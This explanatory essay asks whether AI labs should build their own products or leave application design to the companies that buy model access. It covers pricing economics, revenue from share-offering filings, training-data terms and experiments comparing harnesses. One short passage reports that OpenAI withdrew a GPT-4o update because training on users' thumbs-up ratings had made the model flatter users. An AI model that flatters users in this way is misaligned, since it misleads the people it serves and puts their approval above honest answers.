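# Should AI developers build end-user products, or leave application design to others?

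## What labs sell, and how they came to build products

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train leading general-purpose models. They make money from these models in two main ways. They sell other companies access to them, and they build their own products on them. Most labs now do both. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models and runs the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and also sells Claude Code, a tool for programmers. A startup that builds on a lab's model may therefore be competing with its own supplier.

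Besides the startup's founders, the arrangement affects how much labs earn, how good their models become, how much choice buyers have, who can notice misuse, and what people use AI for.

### One request, from lawyer to model and back

Suppose a lawyer uses a paid AI tool to help review a forty-page supply contract. The lawyer uploads the contract and types, "Flag anything unusual in the liability clauses." The browser page or word processor panel where the lawyer does this is the interface.

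The model receives much more than that sentence. The harness, which sits behind the interface, is the software that gives a model instructions, tools, memory and permissions, turning it into a working product. It extracts the text of the contract and puts standing instructions before the lawyer's request, telling the model to act for the buyer, assume English law, cite clause numbers and never invent a case. It may add the law firm's own list of acceptable terms. It also lists the tools the model can use, perhaps a search of the firm's old contracts, and leaves out others, such as sending email.

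The harness then sends the whole bundle through the application programming interface (API), the paid connection that other companies' software uses to send requests to a lab's model. The request can go directly to the lab or through a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The lab's systems then check the account and its usage limits, may screen the text for forbidden uses, and charge by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word.

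The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a search of the firm's old contracts, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The harness then sends the whole conversation back to the model, because the API in its basic form keeps no record between calls. One click by the lawyer can set off dozens of calls. At the end, the harness may check the result, for example by checking whether each quoted clause appears in the contract, and the interface shows the result as comments in the margin.

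One company doesn't have to own all of this path. Harvey, Legora and Robin AI are legal startups that run Claude models at the core of their products, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*. They are application companies, which build products on models that they usually buy from labs. A lawyer who uses such a third-party application deals with the startup and may never have an account with Anthropic. If the lawyer uses a first-party product, one that Anthropic builds on its own model, Anthropic makes nearly every choice along the path.

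| Decision or information | Third-party application | First-party product |
|---|---|---|
| How the model is trained and what it refuses | Lab | Lab |
| Which model handles the request | Application company, from what labs offer | Lab, normally from its own models |
| Instructions, tools and permissions | Application company, within the lab's usage rules | Lab, with some settings for the customer |
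| Price per token, speed and usage limits | Lab | Lab, as an internal matter |
| Price to the lawyer | Application company | Lab |
| When an old version of the model disappears | Lab | Lab |
| Whether the lawyer kept or deleted each suggestion | Application company sees it | Lab can see it |

Unlike a first-party customer, the application company can send the same contract to a different lab's model tomorrow, and the lawyer may not notice. The lab has more power, since it can change the price, withdraw the model or close the account. But it has less information than the table's right-hand column indicates, because it can learn little from the text of a request about whether the answer was useful.

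### From one API to many products

OpenAI began by selling access to its models. It opened its API to outside developers in June 2020, and that September it described the API as its first commercial product and said it had received tens of thousands of applications for it (OpenAI 2020). In the same notice, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would license GPT-3, the language model behind the API, for its own products and services. In the June announcement, OpenAI had said that one reason for selling a product was the need for funding. It left outside developers to find uses for the model, and hoped they would make tools that were "hard to imagine today". Early users included the search company Algolia, the study service Quizlet and the forum site Reddit.

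When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it looked at first like a small departure from that plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it an "early demo" and "very much a research release" in launch messages that the programmer Simon Willison has preserved. Willison also recalls a later Forbes report that OpenAI had nearly decided not to release it. Within months ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world, and the companies that had built on the API were competing with their own supplier.

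In May 2023 Altman met about twenty developers and startup heads in London, and quite a few told him they were nervous that OpenAI might compete with them. Raza Habib of the startup Humanloop attended and wrote a blog post about the meeting. *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* now contains only an opening paragraph, a biography and a notice that the content was removed at OpenAI's request. Copies of the full text survive, including one that a reader saved to Readwise, an article-annotation service. According to its fourth heading, OpenAI would avoid competing with its customers "other than with ChatGPT". Altman reportedly told the group that OpenAI would release no products beyond ChatGPT. He justified the exception by saying that great platform companies had historically had one killer app, and that by running ChatGPT, OpenAI would improve its API by using it as a customer. ChatGPT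 was to be "a super smart assistant for work", and OpenAI would leave many other uses alone.

*A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023), which reported on the post and its removal, gives a narrower version of the assurance, covering only "consumer-facing" products. Neither Habib nor OpenAI immediately answered Kahn's requests for comment. Kahn was working from Habib's post, so the broader wording is more likely to be what Habib heard. The difference now matters because OpenAI has since released business and programming products that break the broad promise but arguably keep the narrow one. Even the broad promise had a large exception, because it allowed a super smart assistant for work, which can review a contract. The promise was also an oral statement of plans at a private meeting, known from one participant's notes, and no developer could have held OpenAI to it.

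The conflict first became serious in programming. Programmers had long used Anthropic's models to write code, often through Cursor, an AI code editor whose maker bought much of its model supply from Anthropic. In February 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) calls the launch "a spectacular success" and notes that it put Anthropic in direct competition with one of its best customers. According to figures from the market researcher CB Insights, cited by Brookings, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together hold more than 70% of it. Cursor's main supplier became its competitor, but Cursor kept a large business, so the case gives some support to each side of the argument.

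In February 2026, Anthropic took the same approach to other professions by releasing plugins for legal and financial work in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks. In the example of the lawyer's contract, such a plugin is a ready-made part of the harness, supplying the specialised instructions and connections that a legal AI startup would otherwise sell. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell information and software to lawyers, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, since law firms and banks will still want an outside vendor to monitor and validate software they rely on for important work. The fall reflected investors' expectations, and neither company had yet lost its customers.

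In April, images on X appeared to show an app builder inside Claude's chat window that would generate a working application from a simple prompt. Generating apps this way is the entire product of Lovable, a Swedish startup and Anthropic customer. Weeks later, Anthropic released Claude for Legal, aimed at the market served by Harvey, Legora and Robin AI. Tech Policy Press likens the pattern to "sherlocking", an old software term for a platform's owner building in a feature that a smaller company had been selling. The term comes from a case in which Apple made an outside developer's popular tool redundant.

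Other labs were moving in the same direction. OpenAI updated Codex, its coding product, in early February 2026 and soon afterwards released Frontier, a platform on which businesses build, deploy and oversee AI programs that carry out office workflows. With Frontier, OpenAI entered the business of getting AI to work inside a client's organisation, which consultants and software vendors had regarded as theirs. Google sells the coding tools Gemini Code Assist and Antigravity, and a set of business applications called Gemini Enterprise. Brookings argues that labs are making this move for financial reasons, because models are becoming interchangeable while the cost of the computers behind them keeps rising.

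### The range of strategies

Some labs have not followed this path. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, sells neither a model nor an application, and its founders gave freedom from commercial pressure as a reason. A company can do this only as long as its investors will fund research that brings in no revenue.

Few companies now mainly supply models, as OpenAI did between the summer of 2020 and the end of 2022. Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's service, come closest. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5 has coding abilities similar to those of American models, according to Brookings, and costs application developers far less to use. Although Zhipu also runs a chatbot, it matters to other companies because they can build on its models.

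Anthropic supplies its models widely and builds its own products in selected fields. According to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, the company has kept to business users and coding and stayed out of image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools. EMARKETER expects 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. Rijo notes from Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company has no advertising business.

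The split between a lab's business and consumer customers does not show how far it competes with the companies that build on its models. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business products rather than consumer subscriptions, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. But a business customer may be buying API access for its own software or Claude Code, a finished product, for its programmers. Only the API sale makes Anthropic a supplier to application companies.

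Google owns more stages of the AI supply chain than any other lab. It designs its own AI chips, runs the data centres that hold them, trains Gemini, sells access to it, and puts it into search, email, office software and Android phones. Economists call this vertical integration, meaning that one company owns two or more successive stages of supply. Google still works with competitors, though. It resells Claude through its cloud business, and it supplies the AI model that Apple, its rival in phones, chose to use instead of training one at comparable cost. OpenAI has also become more integrated, with a mass consumer product, coding and business tools, and an API, but it depends far more than Google on other companies' hardware.

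A lab can also move along this range quickly. OpenAI went from pure supplier to owner of the leading consumer chatbot in two and a half years, and Anthropic added coding, finance and law to its own products in about fifteen months. A startup that picks a supplier based on its current strategy is guessing that the strategy will last.

### What labs tell their customers

Anthropic set out its current position in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026, which an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says it may compete with startups in the application layer from "time to time", in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026). In his reported assurance, Altman was calming developers and named one product as the limit. Anthropic was writing for investors,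 who lose if the company limits its own options, and it kept its freedom to enter new markets. Its statement is the more candid of the two, but the founder of an AI accounting startup could not tell from those phrases whether accounting is the next category. "Time to time" also seems slightly at odds with a spring in which Anthropic moved against two groups of its own customers within weeks.

Labs' contracts also limit how customers can compete with them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". Brookings interprets this as covering applications as well as models, which would let Anthropic treat Cursor's editor, or a legal or financial tool, as a breach. Google bars developers from using its services to develop competing models, and OpenAI bars them from using its models' output for that purpose. Brookings concludes that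 all the major providers have an explicit policy that lets them cut off rival application developers. The clauses it quotes support this only for Anthropic, because the Google and OpenAI clauses concern rival models and would not obviously apply to a contract-review tool.

Anthropic's practice has also been milder than the widest reading of its terms. Enforcing the clause against every competing application would have meant dropping Harvey, Legora and Robin AI, which were all running on Claude when Claude for Legal appeared. Anthropic has cut off some customers, mostly ones with ties to rival labs. The contract therefore shows application companies fairly well what Anthropic has kept the right to do, but they can't rely on it to predict what Anthropic will do in the near term.

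### Three questions

Complaints about labs and their products often run together three questions, and a person can answer each of them differently.

Someone who opposes labs building products would want Anthropic to sell Claude and leave contract review to companies like Harvey. Brookings rejects a ban on labs building products, arguing that labs bring skills and resources to fields like coding that benefit the people who use the tools.

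A lab that builds its own products has to decide whether to keep supplying the companies that compete with them. Anthropic, for example, could build a legal tool and refuse to sell Claude to other companies that make legal tools, or it could build the same tool and sell Claude to everyone. Lawyers could use Anthropic's tool in either case, but they would have a choice of products that run on Claude only if Anthropic also sold to its competitors.

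If a lab supplies its rivals, the terms matter too. They include price, whether Harvey gets a new model on the same day and at the same speed as Anthropic's own legal team, how much warning it gets before an old version is withdrawn, and what Anthropic may learn from Harvey's traffic. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, has proposed a rule against unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions. Brookings endorses the rule, which would still let labs build what they like. A founder who is angry about Claude for Legal may object only to the chance that it will run on a better Claude than the one Anthropic sells to its rivals.

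## Why selling models alone may not pay

A lab that sells only model access has to fund all its research and training from what other companies pay per token. The main financial argument for building products is that competition between labs could push that price too low to cover those costs. Customers find a finished product, such as a contract-review tool, harder to replace than a model, so its owner may be able to charge well above the cost of the tokens it uses.

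### A price war between interchangeable models

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the underlying problem in 1883. Suppose two labs sell models that legal startups regard as identical, and producing another million tokens costs each lab $2 in computing (the marginal cost). If one lab charges $10, the other can take every customer by charging $9.90, and the first then gains by charging $9.80. Each cut is profitable as long as the price is above $2, so the price falls to $2. At that price, neither lab recovers any of what it spent on training, which might be a billion dollars. Economists call this a paradox because just two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost.

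Most industries escape this outcome because their products differ or their customers are slow to switch. *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur, argues that frontier models fit Bertrand's conditions unusually well.

Some argue that models are largely interchangeable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and hundreds of public benchmarks let buyers see how close they are. Cheaper open-weight models are also good enough for a growing share of work. Apple avoids such comparisons by selling ease of use and brand, which benchmarks don't measure.

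This is the condition I would expect a coding customer to dispute first.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real programming tasks, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (PitchBook, 2026). Such leads can be short. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to a period of weaker practical quality in its models relative to rivals, along with seasonal effects and customers' concerns about data retention. If he is right, customers moved quickly because they could tell the models apart. That supports Bertrand's condition that switching is easy, but weakens the condition that the products are interchangeable.

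The other conditions are closer to being met. Knowledge spreads fast between labs, so they spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly. Railways and utilities sometimes colluded to keep prices up, but labs would struggle to do this because so many cheaper models are just behind the frontier. Routing software makes it easy for customers to redirect requests from one lab to another. Bertrand's model has a single round of pricing and no switching costs, as Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge, so it describes a tendency and can't predict an exact price.

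An earlier paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), starts from the same costs but reaches nearly the opposite forecast. Because training is very expensive and each extra answer is cheap, a lab's average cost falls as it serves more customers. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several, and they expect intense competition only behind the frontier. Both forecasts could come true in sequence, since a price war that kept labs from recovering their training costs would drive them out until a survivor could raise its prices. Three years later, at least three labs remain at the frontier, but investors have been paying to keep them there. Anthropic alone raised $110.8 billion in financing in the first half of 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh,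 2026), a newsletter analysis of its share-offering documents.

### Railways, fibre and a very large sum

Narayanan and Kapur looked at what happened in six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and commercial aviation. American railways returned an estimated 15% a year on capital through 1860, when demand exceeded capacity. Capacity then caught up, and many railway companies went bankrupt. In the late 1990s telecoms companies expanded fibre capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared, while companies that built on the cheap network prospered. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit, which often doesn't cover the cost of their capital.

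Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are partial exceptions. Cloud companies locked in customers with managed services, long spending commitments and fees for moving data out. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC won a near-monopoly in making the most advanced chips. On this evidence, a company that builds infrastructure can keep good margins if it becomes more like a software company or has hardly any competitors.

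Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton colleague of the two researchers, instead thinks regulation was the main reason that railway, electricity and telecoms companies could not keep more of the value they created. If he is right, their history is a weaker guide to AI, where no regulator sets the price of a token. But he takes a similar view of the labs' incentives. He thinks the speed of the AI build-out makes economic sense only if the companies involved expect to lock customers in, and he expects most of the lock-in to come from alliances between cloud companies and labs, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. On this view, the investment depends on revenue from applications and services that customers can't easily leave, because selling easily replaced tokens would not repay it.

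Labs could in theory operate on thin margins by selling enormous volumes. Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much revenue this would require. They start from an estimated $4–8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s and assume that the industry must recover it over five years, or $0.8–1.6 trillion a year. At a 5% profit margin, that would require $16–32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's annual output.

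This calculation probably overstates the problem. Airlines report net margin after deducting a yearly share of the cost of their equipment. AI companies earning a 5% net margin on that definition would already be recovering their investment, and the 5% would come on top. If their running costs equalled their yearly equipment costs, revenue of roughly $1.7–3.4 trillion a year would cover both and leave 5%. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the required revenue is still 25 to 50 times Anthropic's current annual pace. The industry would still need huge growth, but thin margins no longer look arithmetically impossible.

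### How a product keeps its price

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways out for a lab. It can gain near-monopoly control of the model market, or move "up the stack" into products and services built on models. They think the first is highly unlikely because it would take a sudden leap in capability that left every rival behind. Anthropic is less dismissive of that route. Mowshowitz reads the company's share-offering documents as putting AI that improves itself at the centre of its business plan, with a warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to get there. A lab can pursue both routes at once, but the product route doesn't require it to get far ahead of its rivals.

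Stored information is a product's most obvious protection against being replaced. A law firm that has used one contract-review tool for three years may have filled it with past contracts, preferred wording, lawyers' corrections and tests for checking the output. The underlying model may be easy to replace, but the firm would have to rebuild the rest. A tool also becomes harder to replace when it is part of a workflow, for example when it routes each risky clause to the right partner for approval. But much of the important data is already in systems owned by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where labs can't easily reach it. Labs could instead control the software that coordinates AI agents across those systems, but open standards may keep that software simple and easy to replace.

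Contracts can also keep customers from leaving, and labs offer multi-year agreements, prepaid credits and discounts for committed spending. The essay doubts this will work, because experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave and competition authorities can easily spot a contract designed to trap people. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* also advises buyers to resist long-term contracts. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and have made no multi-year commitment, according to Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026).

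Companies that already sell office software can bundle AI with it. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365, and Google puts Gemini into Workspace, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra and separate suppliers struggle to match the price. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable office suite, so bundling is mostly a threat to them.

Other protections come from a product's users. People get used to one tool, lose practice at doing the work unaided, and may grow attached to a model's personality. Clients who can't judge legal advice even after receiving it tend to stay with a firm they trust, and buyers of AI-written analysis may do the same. Marketplaces could also help keep users, since a platform becomes more useful as more developers build for it. So far, though, OpenAI's GPT Store has been unsuccessful, and the range of Claude plugins is too small to keep anyone from switching.

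Once clients are reluctant to leave, a lab could collect a share of the value it creates by charging for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint resolved. But both sides could cheat. A client could pack several problems into one complaint, and the lab could close complaints without fixing them. Labs might earn most by selling AI agents as "digital workers", because they would then be competing for the money companies spend on wages as well as software. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major lab. An agent that holds a whole team's unwritten knowledge would be very hard to replace, so Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist it.

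Given so many doubts, the essay makes a stronger case that API sellers lack protection than that labs will obtain it. The protections also belong to whoever owns the application. If Harvey stores the law firm's contracts and corrections, the firm will find it harder to leave Harvey, even for a tool built by Anthropic.

### One margin or two

Another argument for integration is that it can lower prices for customers. When a supplier and the company it sells to both have pricing power, each adds its own markup, and the final price can be higher than a single monopolist would charge. Economists call this double marginalisation.

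Suppose demand for contract reviews is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number sold. At a price of 100 nobody buys, and each price cut of 1 brings one more sale. The model output for each review costs the lab 10 to produce, and the application company has no other costs. The lab and the application company are both monopolists.

If the lab charges w for each review, the application company earns (100 − Q − w) × Q. Its profit is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. Knowing this, the lab chooses w to maximise (w − 10) × (100 − w)/2, so it charges 55. The application company then sells 22.5 reviews at 77.5 each. The lab earns 1,012.50 and the application company 506.25, for a joint profit of 1,518.75.

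A company that owned both stages would maximise its profit, (100 − Q − 10) × Q, by selling 45 reviews at 55 each, and would earn 2,025. Customers would pay less and buy twice as many reviews, and the owners would earn a third more. Everyone gains because the separate application company ignored how its markup reduced the lab's sales.

If competition between labs pushes the model price down to 10, as in Bertrand's account, the application company has the same cost as the integrated company did, so it also charges 55 and sells 45 reviews. If a lab then takes over this business, the lab gains the profit of 2,025, but the customer still pays 55.

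| Arrangement | Model price | Final price | Lab's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 55 | 77.50 | 1,012.50 | 506.25 |
| One company owns both stages | Internal | 55 | 2,025 | None |
| Model sold at cost to a monopoly application | 10 | 55 | 0 | 2,025 |
| Monopoly lab selling to many competing applications | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 0 |

The argument that integration lowers prices therefore depends on labs being able to mark up their models, whereas the commodity argument applies if they can't. A lab's defenders can't rely fully on both to justify building products in the same market. Between these extremes, integration saves customers less as model prices fall. At a model price of 20, the separate application company charges 60, and integration would save the customer only 5.

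Companies can also remove the double markup by contract. The lab could sell model output at 10 and charge the application company a fixed fee. Any fee between 1,012.50 and 1,518.75 would leave both better off than before, and the final price would again be 55. The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. A monopoly lab whose customers compete fiercely already collects the whole profit without building applications.

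A lab in the third row has the most to gain from a product, but it has to win the application business for less than that business is worth. If the lab bought the application company for the full value of that company's profits, the lab's shareholders would be no richer. The lab needs to build a better or cheaper product, or use some advantage that an outside company lacks. If several labs enter with similar tools, they may compete away the application margin as well.

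### What labs earn from products

Anthropic divides its business into the Claude Platform, which includes the API, and two products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). In the revenue figures reported from the filing, nearly half of revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months, as Fried notes. Neither figure separates API revenue from product revenue, because a company can also run Claude Code through its cloud account.

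The only direct estimate of how Anthropic's revenue splits between the API and subscriptions is a rough one from outside the company. In a May investment memo, Galileo Research (2026) estimated that 70–75% came from API usage billed by the token and 10–15% from subscriptions, with the rest from reserved capacity and enterprise commitments. Narayanan and Kapur also describe Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 as dominated by the API, but think Claude Code's growth could soon change that. According to Mentat, Claude Code was already earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February, about a sixth of the company's revenue.

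These numbers may overstate how much Anthropic earns from supplying other companies' products. Customers can pay for Claude Code by subscription or by the token. If an estimate counts pay-by-token use of Claude Code as API revenue, part of that 70–75% comes from Anthropic's own product.

Annualized revenue figures also need care, because one busy month of coding can raise the estimate for a whole year. Anthropic calculates its "run-rate revenue" by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and the latest month of subscriptions by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column quoted by Willison (2026).

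OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, and its executives describe revenue by type of customer. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders on 14 August 2026 that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, after a split of about 40% business and 60% consumer at the start of the year, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Businesses supplied more than half of revenue in the third quarter, which Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) attributes to coding tools, the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the workplace product ChatGPT Work.

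Nearly half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and its business revenue includes first-party products such as ChatGPT Work as well as the API, so products very probably still bring in most of its money. The total also depends on accounting. In October, OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be about $50 billion, $20 billion less than earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, which would also have raised the apparent share of business customers.

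### Who else might keep the money

Model prices have not yet fallen to cost. Parekh reports that Anthropic spent about $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made its first operating profit, of $974 million. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 10% for the first half of 2026. These figures combine the API with products, so they can't show which of the two earned the margin.

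The research firm SemiAnalysis expects labs to sustain high margins because computing capacity is scarce. Bertrand's undercutting works only if a lab can serve the customers it wins. In the contract-review market, suppose two labs sell directly to customers and each has enough chips for 30 reviews. The highest price at which they can sell all 60 is 40, far above the cost of 10. A lab that charged less would attract customers it couldn't serve, and one that charged more would lose too many sales to benefit.

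Scarcity may keep a lab's prices up, but it also raises the lab's costs, so the lab may have to hand that extra 30 to whoever owns the chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid about $5 billion for short-term computing and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to end as companies build more data centres and models become more efficient. Anthropic's long contracts could then make a price war worse. Tully reports that Anthropic had committed to $895.4 billion of computing by early November, and that about 70% of the infrastructure contracts by value were non-cancellable, according to the October version of the filing. A lab that must pay for chips whether or not it uses them gains from almost any sale that keeps them busy, even at a low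 price.

Even if the profit is in products, labs may not earn it. Microsoft and other business software companies already have the sales teams, contracts and customer records that labs are trying to acquire. Anthropic also depends on several of these companies for computing and sales. Rijo notes that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. All three also sell their own AI products.

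A lab that concentrated on its own products would also give up revenue from uses it would never build for. A tool for checking Norwegian fishing licences might be worth $300,000 a year to the people who need it, too little to justify a product team at Anthropic but enough for a two-person company using the API. Thousands of such uses could add up to a large business, and a lab that sells API access doesn't have to identify any of them in advance. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, nevertheless predicts that frontier labs will let their API businesses decline to protect higher-margin products, leaving most other customers to open models.

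The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect companies at the two ends of the supply chain to earn money from scarcity. At one end are the owners of chips and data centres, and at the other are companies that put models to work inside organisations, where the hard part is changing how people work. OpenAI's costs fit the first half of this account. About 81% of its cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement.

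Narayanan and Kapur agree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo about where the value will end up, but object to their assumption that labs can only sell models. Labs are already sending engineers into clients' offices and forming partnerships with consultants to do the organisational work themselves. Their success so far is uneven. Claude Code is a large business, but Rijo reports that Anthropic earns on average less than $75 a month from each person who uses its enterprise product for work other than coding.

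## How products and models improve each other

A product that earns little can still be worth building if it helps the lab train a better model. People use the product, the lab learns where its model fails, and the next model makes the product better. If this loop is strong enough, a lab that only sells API access will fall behind. But customers' contracts keep much of the data out of training, and in most experiments a lab's own harness adds little to its model's scores.

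### From a failed edit to a better model

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. The model searches the code, edits two files and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the model tries again, and the tests pass. The programmer then rewrites one line by hand because the fix broke refunds. All of this can pass through the harness, so the lab can record the attempts, the test results and the correction.

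The lab's engineers can turn this record into a test. The test consists of the programmer's request, the code as it was before the fix, and a check that both charges and refunds work. The engineers can then run each new model on the test to see whether it makes the same mistake.

They can also use the record for training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a good solution, here the programmer's corrected version. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that passed the check. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a computer can run the check thousands of times, whereas there is no equally easy way to check whether a liability clause is acceptable.

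Training can also fit the model to the product's tools. If the product's file-editing tool works by replacing one exact passage with another, the lab can train the next model on thousands of tasks that use the tool, until the model rarely gets the format wrong. Engineers can then delete instructions that the new model no longer needs.

User feedback can mislead developers, since people sometimes approve of bad answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model flatter users. This happened partly because training had rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

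### What a lab may learn from whom

If the programmer uses Cursor instead, the requests still reach Anthropic's servers. Each request includes the whole conversation so far, including any failed test, so Anthropic can learn more about whether the model succeeded from a coding agent's API traffic than from a single question and answer. But a correction the programmer types by hand may never leave Cursor's editor, and Anthropic may not learn whether the fix stayed in the code.

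Contracts are the larger obstacle. These were the labs' standard terms on training at the end of 2025:

| Account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user's setting allows it | Uses chats to improve its models unless the user turns off saved activity |
| Business product | No training by default | No training by default | No training without permission |
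| API | No training unless the customer opts in | No training by default | No training on paid use, but free use may be included in most countries |

Labs can change these terms. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not normally train on consumer chats. It then began asking users of its free and personal paid plans whether it could, and said it would keep data from those who agreed for up to five years and data from those who didn't for 30 days. The choice also covers Claude Code used through a personal plan.

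Anthropic can therefore train on a freelance programmer's sessions, but normally not on those of a bank's programmers using a company account. A law firm that buys Anthropic's legal tool on a business plan is a first-party customer, but its contracts also stay out of training unless it agrees otherwise. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so its highest-paying customers probably contribute the least training data.

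Labs can still learn from business customers through complaints, error counts and engineers who work in clients' offices. They can also learn from their own staff, who use the products all day. If customers report that a model keeps missing caps on liability in contracts, the lab can pay lawyers to write new training examples without using any client's documents. A lab that sells only an API can do much of this too, but it has to rely on application companies to report what went wrong.

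### Does a lab's own harness get more from its model?

If developing a model and its product together works well, Claude should do better in Claude Code than in another developer's harness. Researchers can test this by running the same model in different harnesses.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared the two labs' harnesses with METR's own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and rate them. To judge the uncertainty, METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the data.

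A second experiment, reported in *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own agent software, or harnesses, with an independent harness called deepagents. Arjmandi ran 80 programming tasks twice in each harness. The tasks were private, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training.

The third used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code and two independent harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They also repeated runs without changing anything to measure how much scores vary by chance.

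| Comparison | Lab's harness | Independent harness | Difference and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resamples |
| METR, GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | Codex ahead in 14.5% of resamples |
| Arjmandi, Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) |
| Arjmandi, GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9) |
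| Liu and Han, Opus 5.5, 391 tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | +2.0 points (90% interval +0.4 to +3.9) |

None of these comparisons shows a clear win for the lab's harness. Claude Code's two-point lead on Opus 5.5 is the most precise result, but it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, against 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. Across all seven models, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of these hard tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while swapping the model changed 26%.

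Both studies have gaps. Arjmandi's intervals are wide enough to include effects of several points in either direction, and he deliberately included many tasks on which the two labs' systems had disagreed. METR tested the products without the human user they were designed for, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help when no user was there to reply. METR also left out GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had tuned for Codex and which would have been a better test of joint development. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be large.

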